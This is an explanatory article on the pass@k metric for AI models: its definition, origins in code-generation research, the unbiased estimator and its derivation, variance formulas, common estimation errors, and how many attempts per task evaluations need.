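# Pass@k: estimating a model's success over repeated attempts, and what pass@1 and pass@8 show

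## What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the probability that an AI model succeeds at a task at least once in k independent attempts. For a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, it is the mean of those probabilities over the tasks. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The score comes from research on models that write computer programs, where automated tests can mark each attempt right or wrong. Researchers now also use it for mathematics, geometry and agents that do office work with software tools. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, treat it as a measure of a model's "capability ceiling" and pair it with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

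### Why one task gets many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then selects one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this selection as a weighted random choice. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. An early choice can commit the rest of the answer to a different algorithm or a different first step in a proof, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next.

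Repeated attempts often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because of the load on the server. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. Once the researchers made the arithmetic independent of the load, all 1,000 texts were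 identical.

Since attempts vary, each task has a success probability p, the chance that a single attempt at it succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p for a fixed agent and a fixed grader, and point out that it stays the same across repeated attempts, though its value is usually unknown. p depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the checker, which is the program or rule that marks an attempt as a success or a failure. A stricter set of tests can therefore lower p even if the model doesn't change. If a model gave the same answer to a task every time, p would be 0 or 1 for every task, and pass@k would equal pass@1 for any k.

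### The definition

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.1 for a task, the chance of solving it at least once is 10% with one attempt, 19% with two, 34% with four, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, because it only helps if all the earlier ones failed. The second attempt adds 9 percentage points, while the eighth adds fewer than 5. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

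The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning each is a fresh sample from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The formula doesn't apply when a programmer shows the model its own error message and asks again.

For a benchmark of M tasks, pass@k is the mean of the M per-task values. The order of the two steps matters, as three tasks from a well-known coding benchmark show. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the success probabilities of their model on them as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula turns these into the following values:

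| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 77.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| Mean of the three | 35.8% | 60.5% | 79.8% |

Putting the mean success probability of 35.8% into the formula would give a pass@8 of 97% instead of 60.5%. The average hides the fact that the easy task has no room left to improve and that eight attempts barely help on the hard one. Researchers therefore compute pass@k for each task and then average the results, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), rather than pooling all the attempts on a benchmark.

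Occasionally p is known exactly. In the image-classification experiments of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model directly assigns a probability to the correct label, so the researchers put that number into the formula without making any attempts. When a model reasons through thousands of tokens before answering, nobody can read p off directly, so researchers have to estimate it by making attempts and counting the successes.

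### From pseudocode to Codex

The idea of counting a task as solved if any of several programs works goes back to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019). Its system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, starting with the combination the model rated most probable. Each trial compiled one program and ran it on a few public tests. The system then submitted one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The measure was "success rate at B", the share of test examples the system solved within a budget of B trials. Taking only the top translation of each line solved 25.6%, and a search with 100 trials solved 44.7%.

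These trials were not independent, because the search never tried the same combination twice, and its better versions used compiler errors to steer away from lines that looked faulty. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), a follow-up on the same data, also used a budget of B attempts per problem.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the measure its present form in 2021. They credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, though *SPoC* itself does not use that name, and they replaced the ordered search with independent samples from a language model. They also built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, each with a function signature, a description of what the function should do and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions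 to many existing problems. To compute the score, they made n = 200 attempts per task, counted the c successes, and used the now-standard estimator 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

The paper's model, Codex, was a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 with extra training on code. It solved 28.8% of the HumanEval tasks with one attempt per task, 46.8% with ten, and 70.2% with 100 (the paper's results table has 72.3% for the last figure). GPT-3 solved none with one attempt. If Codex's success probability had been 28.8% on every task, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, so its successes must have been heavily concentrated on some of the tasks.

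These results are now dated. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o already has a published pass@1 of 87.2% on HumanEval+, which uses the same 164 tasks as HumanEval with more tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that current models with widely different scores on business tasks score much closer together on HumanEval+.

For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the greater diversity of samples at high temperature. On a single task, though, more diversity can help only by raising p, since pass@k depends on nothing else for a given k. The best temperature changes with k because a change in temperature can raise p on some tasks and lower it on others. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6 on an easy task and raises it from 0.001 to 0.02 on a hard one. The mean pass@1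 falls from 40% to 31%, while the mean pass@100 rises from 55% to 93%. A pass@1 and a pass@100 each measured at its own best temperature therefore belong to different pass@k curves.

### Picking one answer out of k

Pass@k credits a model with solving a task if at least one of k attempts is correct, but a user usually wants one answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, someone who already knows the tests, pick the best of k samples. They compared the oracle with a rule that does not require knowing the tests, which was to pick the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when the rule picked the answer and 77.5% when the oracle did.

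When answers are numbers or short phrases, a popular alternative is majority voting, which samples many answers and submits the most common one. Its accuracy equals pass@k at k = 1, but the two can diverge as k grows. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a task 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sixteen attempts will include the right answer 99.7% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as more samples are added. Pass@k can never fall as k grows, whereas a theorem in *Best-of-Majority* (2025) shows that majority voting does not necessarily improve steadily with more samples.

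In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) compared pass@k with the accuracy of rules for selecting one answer from the same attempts. They had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answer 441 hard geometry problems 16 times each, and froze the answers before applying any selection rule. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time. Majority voting got 33.6%, and taking the answer scored highest by a second model, trained to judge correctness, got 36.5%. Their best rule, a vote weighted by those scores, got 38.0%. Pass@16 was 68.9%, which is the upper bound for any method of choosing among those answers. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised pass@k by more than 8 points but barely changed the weighted vote's accuracy. Many of the additional correct answers appeared only once or twice among the 16, and when the right answer appeared only once, the weighted vote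 selected it less than 5% of the time.

How much of this gap a user can close depends on whether they can check answers at the moment of use. In the Codex paper, the model solved 4.1% of the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems, with one attempt and 25.0% with 1,000. Each problem came with three worked examples of input and output. When the researchers discarded every attempt that failed any of these examples, a single attempt from the remainder solved 22.8%. Three examples are a weak test of a program, but they were enough to recover nearly all of the oracle's gain. A user with no way to check a geometry answer will fall much further short of the oracle's figure.

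### The statistics behind the score

If a model makes n independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of success, the number of successes c follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly i successes is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, the average number of successes is one, but the chance of none is 35% and the chance of exactly two is 19%. So the observed pass rate c/n could easily be 0% or 20% when the true rate is 10%.

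An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repeated evaluations and the true value. The pass rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of p because its overestimates and underestimates balance out on average. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and for c/n it equals p(1 − p)/n. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the score. In the example, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points. Making 1,000 attempts instead of ten, a hundred times as many, would reduce it to a tenth of that, just under 1 point.

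An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. The simplest way to measure pass@8 is to make exactly eight attempts and record a 1 if any of them succeeds and a 0 otherwise. For a task with p = 0.1, 57% of evaluations would record a 1. That is right on average, but any single evaluation gives either 0 or 100%, with a standard error of about 50 percentage points. Because of this scatter, Chen and colleagues made more than k attempts and used a formula that draws on all of them.

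A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. A common approximation is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. The main benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* has 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each. On it, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.5%, with an interval from 62.8% to 70.2%. That range is wide for more than 10,000 attempts. The interval comes from resampling the tasks, so it allows for the chance that another set of similar tasks would have been easier or harder.

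### Base models and RLVR

Much of the current interest in pass@k comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) used pass@k to track this kind of training, with 20 attempts per task during training and 128 for deeper evaluations.

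RLVR can raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which also determines pass@k. If the base model occasionally solves a task, training can reinforce the successful attempts and raise p from, say, 0.1 to 0.8. Common methods compare each attempt with others at the same task, so when every attempt fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from. The model can then improve on that task only through what it learns on other tasks.

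## The unbiased estimator: derivation, computation and common errors

Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times and succeeds twice, and a researcher wants to estimate its pass@8. In the usual notation, n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8. Researchers use three methods to estimate pass@k from such counts, and the methods give different results.

The simplest estimate uses a single batch of exactly eight attempts, say the first eight, and scores it 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The score depends on where the two successes happened to fall, and the other eight attempts don't affect it.

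The plug-in estimator puts the observed pass rate c/n where the definition of pass@k has p:

plug-in estimate = 1 − (1 − c/n)^k = 1 − (14/16)^8 = 0.656

The unbiased estimator is the share of all possible groups of eight attempts that contain at least one success. Sixteen attempts contain C(16, 8) = 12,870 different groups of eight. A group without a success has to come entirely from the 14 failures, and there are C(14, 8) = 3,003 of those. So 23.3% of the groups contain only failures, and the estimate is what remains:

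unbiased estimate = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) = 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.767

The two formulas differ by 11 percentage points on the same 16 attempts. Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a smaller case with three successes in ten attempts and k = 5. The plug-in formula gives 0.832 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.917. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, so they give the same pass@1.

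### Why the formula is right on average

The shortest proof that the estimator is unbiased follows its construction. Any k attempts chosen before seeing the results, such as attempts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 16 for k = 8, are independent, so the chance that they include a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the task's pass@k. The estimator averages over all such choices, and an average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value too. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses this proof as the starting point for a method that trains models to raise pass@k directly.

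The groups overlap heavily, so their results are correlated. The correlation affects the estimator's variance but not its expected value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are correlated.

Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure groups is a sum over the possible values i of c:

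Σ [C(n−i, k)/C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), for i from 0 to n − k

The sum stops at n − k because with more successes than that, fewer than k failures remain and no all-failure group exists. The key step is the identity C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n−k, i). Both sides count the ways to pick i successes and k separate failures out of n attempts; the left side picks the successes first and the right side picks the failures first. Substituting it cancels C(n, k) and leaves:

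(1 − p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i)

The remaining terms are all the probabilities in a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, so they sum to 1. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore (1 − p)^k, and the estimator's expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

### Why no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance

An average of this kind is a U-statistic, where the U stands for unbiased. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines a U-statistic in general as the average, over every group of k observations in the data, of a function whose value doesn't depend on the order of the observations. For pass@k, the function is the maximum of k results, with a success coded as 1 and a failure as 0.

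This U-statistic also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate of pass@k from the same n attempts. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), a paper on predicting a classifier's accuracy with more categories, uses the equivalent result for powers of a success probability. The result also applies to pass@k, which is one minus a power of the failure probability.

Once c is known, the order of the results contains no further information about p, because every arrangement of the c successes among the n positions is equally likely whatever p is. An estimate that depends on the order, such as the single batch, therefore has extra variance unrelated to the model. Averaging it over all arrangements keeps the expected value and can only reduce the variance.

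Suppose the researcher splits the 16 attempts into two batches of eight, scores each batch 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise, and averages the two scores. The result is 0.5 if both successes fall in the same batch, which has probability 7/15, and 1 otherwise. Averaging over all possible splits gives 7/15 × 0.5 + 8/15 × 1 = 0.767, the same figure as the unbiased formula.

Averaging any unbiased method this way gives that formula, because only one function of c has the right expected value for every p. If there were two, their difference would have an expected value of zero for every p. That expected value is a common factor times a polynomial in p/(1 − p), and a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients, so the two functions would be identical.

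### How far the plug-in falls short

With p = 0.1 and n = k = 8, a short table covers every outcome:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 0.656 | 1 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.900 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 3.8% | 0.977 or more | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The true pass@8 is 0.57. The plug-in estimator averages 0.42, a bias of almost 15 points, even though the pass rate c/n it uses is unbiased.

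The observed pass rate c/n is unbiased, but plugging it into 1 − (1 − x)^k gives a pass@k score that is too low on average when k is above 1. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a pass rate that is too low lowers the score more than an equally large error upwards raises it. For example, pass rates of 0 and 0.2 average to 0.1, which corresponds to a pass@8 of 0.57, but their own pass@8 values are 0 and 0.83, which average to only 0.42. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that on a curve that bends downwards, the average of the values never exceeds the value at the average. For pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, the curve bends upwards, so plugging in c/n makes the score too high on average, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*.

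Chen and colleagues describe the plug-in as drawing k attempts from the pool of n with replacement. In the example with 14 failures among 16 attempts, the chance that the first draw is a failure is 14/16. If we put that failure back, the chance for the second draw is still 14/16, but if we leave it out, the chance falls to 13/15. Drawing with replacement therefore produces too many all-failure groups.

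At k = 2, the plug-in estimate is too low by p(1 − p)/n on average. It squares the observed failure rate, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which here is p(1 − p)/n. The bias arises because the same noisy rate is used twice. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) avoids this bias when estimating the chance that at least one of k different agents solves a task. It multiplies the agents' observed failure rates and subtracts the product from 1. Each rate comes from a separate batch of runs, so the errors are independent and the estimate is unbiased.

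More attempts shrink the plug-in estimator's bias only slowly. At p = 0.1 and k = 8, the average estimate rises from 42.2% with 8 attempts to 49.1% with 16, 53.7% with 40 and 56.3% with 200, against a true value of 57.0%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. The bias is zero on tasks the model always or never solves, and it is never upward, so adding more tasks to the benchmark doesn't cancel it.

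### Bias is not variance

The plug-in formula's flaw is bias, but some papers reject it for its variance instead. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *QuestA*, a method for training models on hard mathematics problems with partial solutions as hints, that the plug-in has "excessive variance", and they replace it with the unbiased estimator. Chen and colleagues found that the unbiased estimator can have a slightly higher variance than the plug-in when attempts are few. The difference is substantial in the table's example, where the standard error is 50 points for the unbiased estimator and 38 for the plug-in.

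The single batch is the method with high variance, as Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) correctly state in *PythonSaga*, a benchmark of 185 Python problems. The unbiased estimator reduces this variance by using the attempts beyond k. When n = k, there is only one group to average over, so the two methods give the same result. Li and colleagues made at least 2k attempts per problem, which does reduce the variance, so their mistake affects their explanation but not their scores.

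The plug-in's lower variance can make it the better guess for a single task. In the table's case, its typical error, counting bias and scatter together, is about 41 points, against 50 for the unbiased estimator. Across a benchmark the comparison reverses. With 100 such tasks, the random errors largely cancel and the standard errors fall to 3.8 and 5.0 points, but the plug-in's bias is still 15 points. (Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for any n, k and p.)

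### Computing it

The formula is awkward to evaluate as written because the binomial coefficients are huge. C(200, 100), which Chen and colleagues would have needed for pass@100, has 59 digits. With 10,000 attempts and k = 1,000, the coefficient has more than 1,400 digits, far beyond the range of ordinary floating-point numbers. The ratio of the two coefficients is always between 0 and 1, though, and most of the factors cancel:

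C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) = product of (1 − k/j), for j from n − c + 1 to n

There is one factor for each success. For n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8, the product is (1 − 8/15) × (1 − 8/16) = 0.233, as before. In Python:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if not (0 <= c <= n and 1 <= k <= n):
        raise ValueError("need 0 <= c <= n and 1 <= k <= n")
    if n - c < k:            # too few failures to fill a group of k
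        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for j in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / j
    return 1 - all_fail
```

When n − c is less than k, every group of k must include a success, so the estimate is 1. The product formula gives this result without a separate check, because one of its factors is 1 − k/k = 0. A version that uses logarithms of factorials needs the check, because it would otherwise take the factorial of a negative number.

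The estimate can equal 1 even when the true pass@k is lower. With 16 attempts and k = 8, this happens whenever at least nine attempts succeed. An unbiased estimate has to be too high on some runs to balance the runs on which it is too low, so an estimate of 1 here doesn't indicate a flaw in the code.

### Errors of use

Pooling successes across tasks before applying the formula gives wrong scores, even if the function is correct. Suppose a model always solves one task (p = 1) and never solves another (p = 0). Its pass@8 over the two tasks is 50%. Pooling gives a success rate of 50% and therefore a pass@8 of 1 − 0.5^8 = 99.6%. With eight attempts at each task, the pooled counts are n = 16 and c = 8, and the unbiased formula gives 99.99%. The formula treats all 16 attempts as interchangeable, so it in effect counts successes on the easy task as attempts at the impossible one.

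Jensen's inequality also explains this bias. Pooling gives too high a score because p varies between tasks, whereas the plug-in estimate is too low because c/n varies around a fixed p from one evaluation to the next.

#### Counting test cases as attempts

Coding benchmarks often run a dozen or more tests on each program, and people can mistake these tests for attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* gives an example with k = 5. One program passes four of its ten tests, and the formula with n = 10 and c = 4 returns 0.976. Another passes two of five, and the formula returns 1.000. The second program scores higher only because it had fewer tests. Both programs failed, and each is one attempt, so the correct counts for each are n = 1 and c = 0.

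This mistake produced pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98 in the paper's simulated benchmark, which had three artificial agents and eight attempts per task. The correct values were between 0 and 0.125. The paper calls the mistake current practice, but the faulty function it examines belongs to its own evaluation framework, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common the mistake is elsewhere. The distinction between tests and tasks also matters on real software. A coding agent run once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

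Walder and Karkhanis extend the estimator from success or failure to numerical scores, such as the share of tests a program passes, so that partly working programs can receive credit. The estimate is the best score in a group of k attempts, averaged over all such groups. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the six possible pairs have best scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimated expected best score of two attempts is 0.7.

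#### Stopping at the first success

To save money, an evaluator may run a model on each task only until it succeeds. The formula assumes that n was fixed in advance, and its estimates can be far too high here because the last attempt is always a success. With p = 0.1 and no limit on attempts, the average of c/n is 25.6%, while the true pass@1 is 10%. If the evaluator scores any task solved within eight attempts as 1, the estimate of pass@8 averages 80%, while the true value is 57%.

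A milder version of the error is to give extra attempts only to tasks the model has not yet solved. Suppose the evaluator makes eight attempts at a task with p = 0.1, and adds eight more if all of them fail. The average pass rate c/n becomes 12.2% rather than 10%, because the extra attempts can offset an unlucky first batch but never a lucky one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, note more generally that when the number of attempts depends on the results, the success counts no longer follow the distribution that a fixed n would produce.

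The single-batch method still works on data from a run that stopped early. If the evaluator was prepared to make up to 16 attempts, an unbiased estimate of pass@8 is 1 if the first success came within the first eight attempts and 0 otherwise. Stopping early saves attempts, but the estimate has the high variance of a single batch.

#### Asking for k above n

No formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@16 from eight attempts. The probability of any particular sequence of eight results is a product of eight factors, each either p or 1 − p. The expected value of any estimate based on those results is therefore a polynomial in p of degree at most eight. Pass@16 is a polynomial of degree 16, so the two cannot be equal for every p. Walder and Karkhanis derive this limit from a theorem Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950. Estimating pass@k for k greater than the number of attempts requires a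 further assumption, usually about how success probabilities vary across tasks.

If k is larger than n, then n − c is always less than k, so a function that checks only whether n − c < k returns 1 for every task, including those where every attempt failed. A model that solved nothing on a benchmark would get a pass@16 of 100%. The first check in the code above prevents this by raising an error.

When n is at least k, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate than the simple combinatorial formulas. Tironi and colleagues developed a statistical model for estimating scores from few attempts and compared it with these formulas on mathematics and science benchmarks. For k up to n, they found the formulas more accurate in all six comparisons, and they recommend using them in that range.

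### Comparing models with different numbers of attempts

Published evaluations differ widely in n. Yadav and colleagues point out that the developers of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, made 200 attempts per task with open models but 20 with models available only through a paid interface. Yadav and colleagues made 20 with every model.

Scores computed with different n can be compared fairly if both use the unbiased estimator and the same k, with k no larger than the smaller n. The tasks, prompts, checker and sampling rules must also match. In StarCoder, pass@1 and pass@10 are comparable across the two groups, while pass@100 is available only for the open models. The scores with 20 attempts have more random error, but the difference in n does not favor either group.

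Plug-in scores don't have this property. On a task with p = 0.1, the plug-in pass@8 score would average 49.1% for a model that made 16 attempts and 56.3% for an identical model that made 200. A reader could easily mistake this seven-point gap for a difference in ability.

The share of tasks solved at least once across all attempts is even less suitable, because it is pass@n, which is a different quantity for each n. At a success probability of 1%, a model solves a task at least once in 20 attempts 18% of the time, and at least once in 200 attempts 87% of the time. Readers can compute pass@k for both models at any k up to the smaller n if a paper publishes n and c for every task, but they can't convert this share alone to a common k.

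## How many attempts per task

The unbiased estimator is right on average over many evaluations, but a researcher usually runs only one. The likely error in that one estimate of pass@k depends on n, k and the task's success probability p.

### The exact variance

Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the estimator on a single task as a sum:

variance = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)] · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k

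The estimator is an average with one term for each group of k attempts, so its variance is the mean covariance over all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. In the formula, r is the number of attempts shared by two groups of k drawn independently and at random from the same n attempts.

The first bracket is the probability that the two groups share exactly r attempts. For any first group, there are C(k, r) ways to choose the r shared attempts and C(n−k, k−r) ways to choose the second group's other k − r attempts from the n − k outside the first group. C(n, k) is the number of possible second groups.

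The second bracket is the covariance of two groups that share r attempts. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). Two groups with no shared attempts would both fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k). The covariance is the difference between these probabilities, and it grows with r because the second group adds less new information when it shares more attempts with the first. The formula gives the variance of the estimated all-failure probability, and the pass@k estimate has the same variance because it is one minus that estimate.

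The argument is a special case of Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 theory of U-statistics. Milletarì and Kundu also cite related results in an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*.

When a model solves a task with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt and k = 8, taking n = 8 attempts gives only one group of eight. The number of shared attempts, r, is then always 8, so the variance is 0.9^8 − 0.9^16 = 0.245 and the standard error is 0.495. With n = 16, two random groups share four attempts on average, and the standard error falls to 0.314. Scoring two separate batches of eight and averaging them would give 0.350, so using all 12,870 groups lowers the standard error by another 0.036 without any more attempts.

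When both are estimated from the same eight attempts at this task, pass@8 has a standard error of 0.495 and pass@1 has a standard error of 0.106. Reducing the standard error of pass@8 to 0.106 would take 120 attempts.

The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for other values of p and n, calculated from the same formula with k = 8:

| p | True pass@8 | Error of pass@1, n = 8 | Error of pass@8, n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
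|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 3.5 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 7.7 | 47.3 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 10.6 | 49.5 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 16.2 | 23.3 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 17.7 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Pass@8 is noisiest on tasks the model rarely solves, where the pass rate p is around 0.06 to 0.08. At p = 0.5 it is less noisy than pass@1. The slope of the pass@k curve, k(1 − p)^(k−1), determines how much an error in the pass rate changes pass@k. For k = 8 and p = 0.1 the slope is 3.8, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly 4 points in pass@8. At p = 0.5 the same error changes pass@8 by only about 0.06 points.

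### Is pass@k less noisy than pass@1?

Multiplying the variance of the pass rate by the square of that slope gives a simpler approximation:

variance ≈ k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) · p(1 − p)/n

This approximate variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the rate that Walder and Karkhanis prove for large n. It is always too low when k is above 1, because the exact variance includes further positive terms. For p = 0.1 and k = 8, the approximation gives a standard error of 40.6 points with 8 attempts (the exact value is 49.5), 28.7 with 16 (exact 31.4), and 14.3 with 64 (exact 14.7). With few attempts, the exact sum is worth the small extra effort.

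Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive this approximation in their paper on *MaP*, a method for tracking a language model's progress during its initial training, and recommend pass@k as a "low-variance" measure. They compare its variance with that of a single attempt, p(1 − p), so much of the improvement comes from making n attempts instead of one. Averaging the same n attempts into a pass@1 score would also divide the variance by n. When both scores use the same attempts, the variance of pass@k is about k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) times that of pass@1. For k = 8, this ratio is 14.6 at p = 0.1 and falls below 1 only when p exceeds about 0.26.

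Their experiments also gave mixed results. They measured how closely the scores of successive versions of a model followed the order of training, for three models on four benchmarks. Switching from pass@1 to pass@16, with nothing else changed, improved this agreement in eight of the twelve cases and worsened it in four.

### When n equals k

Some papers still estimate pass@k from exactly k attempts per task. *CERO* (2026), which introduces a method for deciding which tasks get more attempts during reinforcement learning, reports pass@16 for three models from 16 attempts per task. Its gains over GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, are 1.71, 0.39 and 1.58 points. Each task scores either 0 or 100, and one lucky success is enough for 100, so gains this small could come from a handful of tasks.

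*SALT* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, reports pass@8 from eight attempts per task. To reduce the noise, it runs the whole evaluation five times and averages the scores. For a task with p = 0.1, that lowers the standard error of pass@8 from 49.5 to 22.1 points. Putting all 40 attempts into the formula at once would lower the error to 18.8 points.

### What zero successes mean

When every attempt at a task fails, the pass@k estimate is 0 for every k. Its estimated standard error is also 0, because evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate for the unknown true success probability p in the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither zero shows that p is 0.

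A confidence limit is more informative here. A model with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 8, the limit is 31%, meaning that a model with a 31% chance of solving a task on each attempt will still fail all eight attempts in 5% of evaluations.

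The corresponding limit on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). When n = k, this is always 95%, whatever k is. Eight failures in eight attempts therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only a pass@8 above 95%. More failures bring the limit down slowly:

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 52.7% |
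| 64 | 4.6% | 31.2% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 17.1% |

The upper confidence limit on pass@8 falls below 10% only after 228 failures in a row. If a list of tasks that a model "cannot solve" is based on eight failed attempts at each, it will probably include some that the model solves fairly often.

The zeros also distort error bars on tasks with a positive p. With p = 0.1 and n = k = 8, 43% of evaluations have no successes, which gives an estimated variance of 0. Averaged over all outcomes, the estimated variance is 0.10, less than half the true variance of 0.245.

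Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don’t Pass@k* that pass@k often ranks models unstably when attempts are few. They propose a Bayesian estimate of p, which combines the observed results with a prior, a distribution of the values p might have before any attempts. If the prior treats all values of p as equally likely, eight failures give an average p of 10% instead of 0, and an average pass@8 of 47%. The error bar is no longer zero, but with so few attempts both estimates depend heavily on the prior.

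### The rule of two to four times k

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, conclude that n should be at least two to four times k. They study diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. To justify the rule, they found the value of p that makes the estimator's variance largest, assumed that every task in a benchmark had that value, and calculated the resulting 95% margin of error. The last row below undoes the averaging over tasks, by multiplying their margins by the square root of the number of tasks:

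| Benchmark | Tasks | n = 32, k = 16 | n = 128, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 974 | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | not given | ±7.9 |
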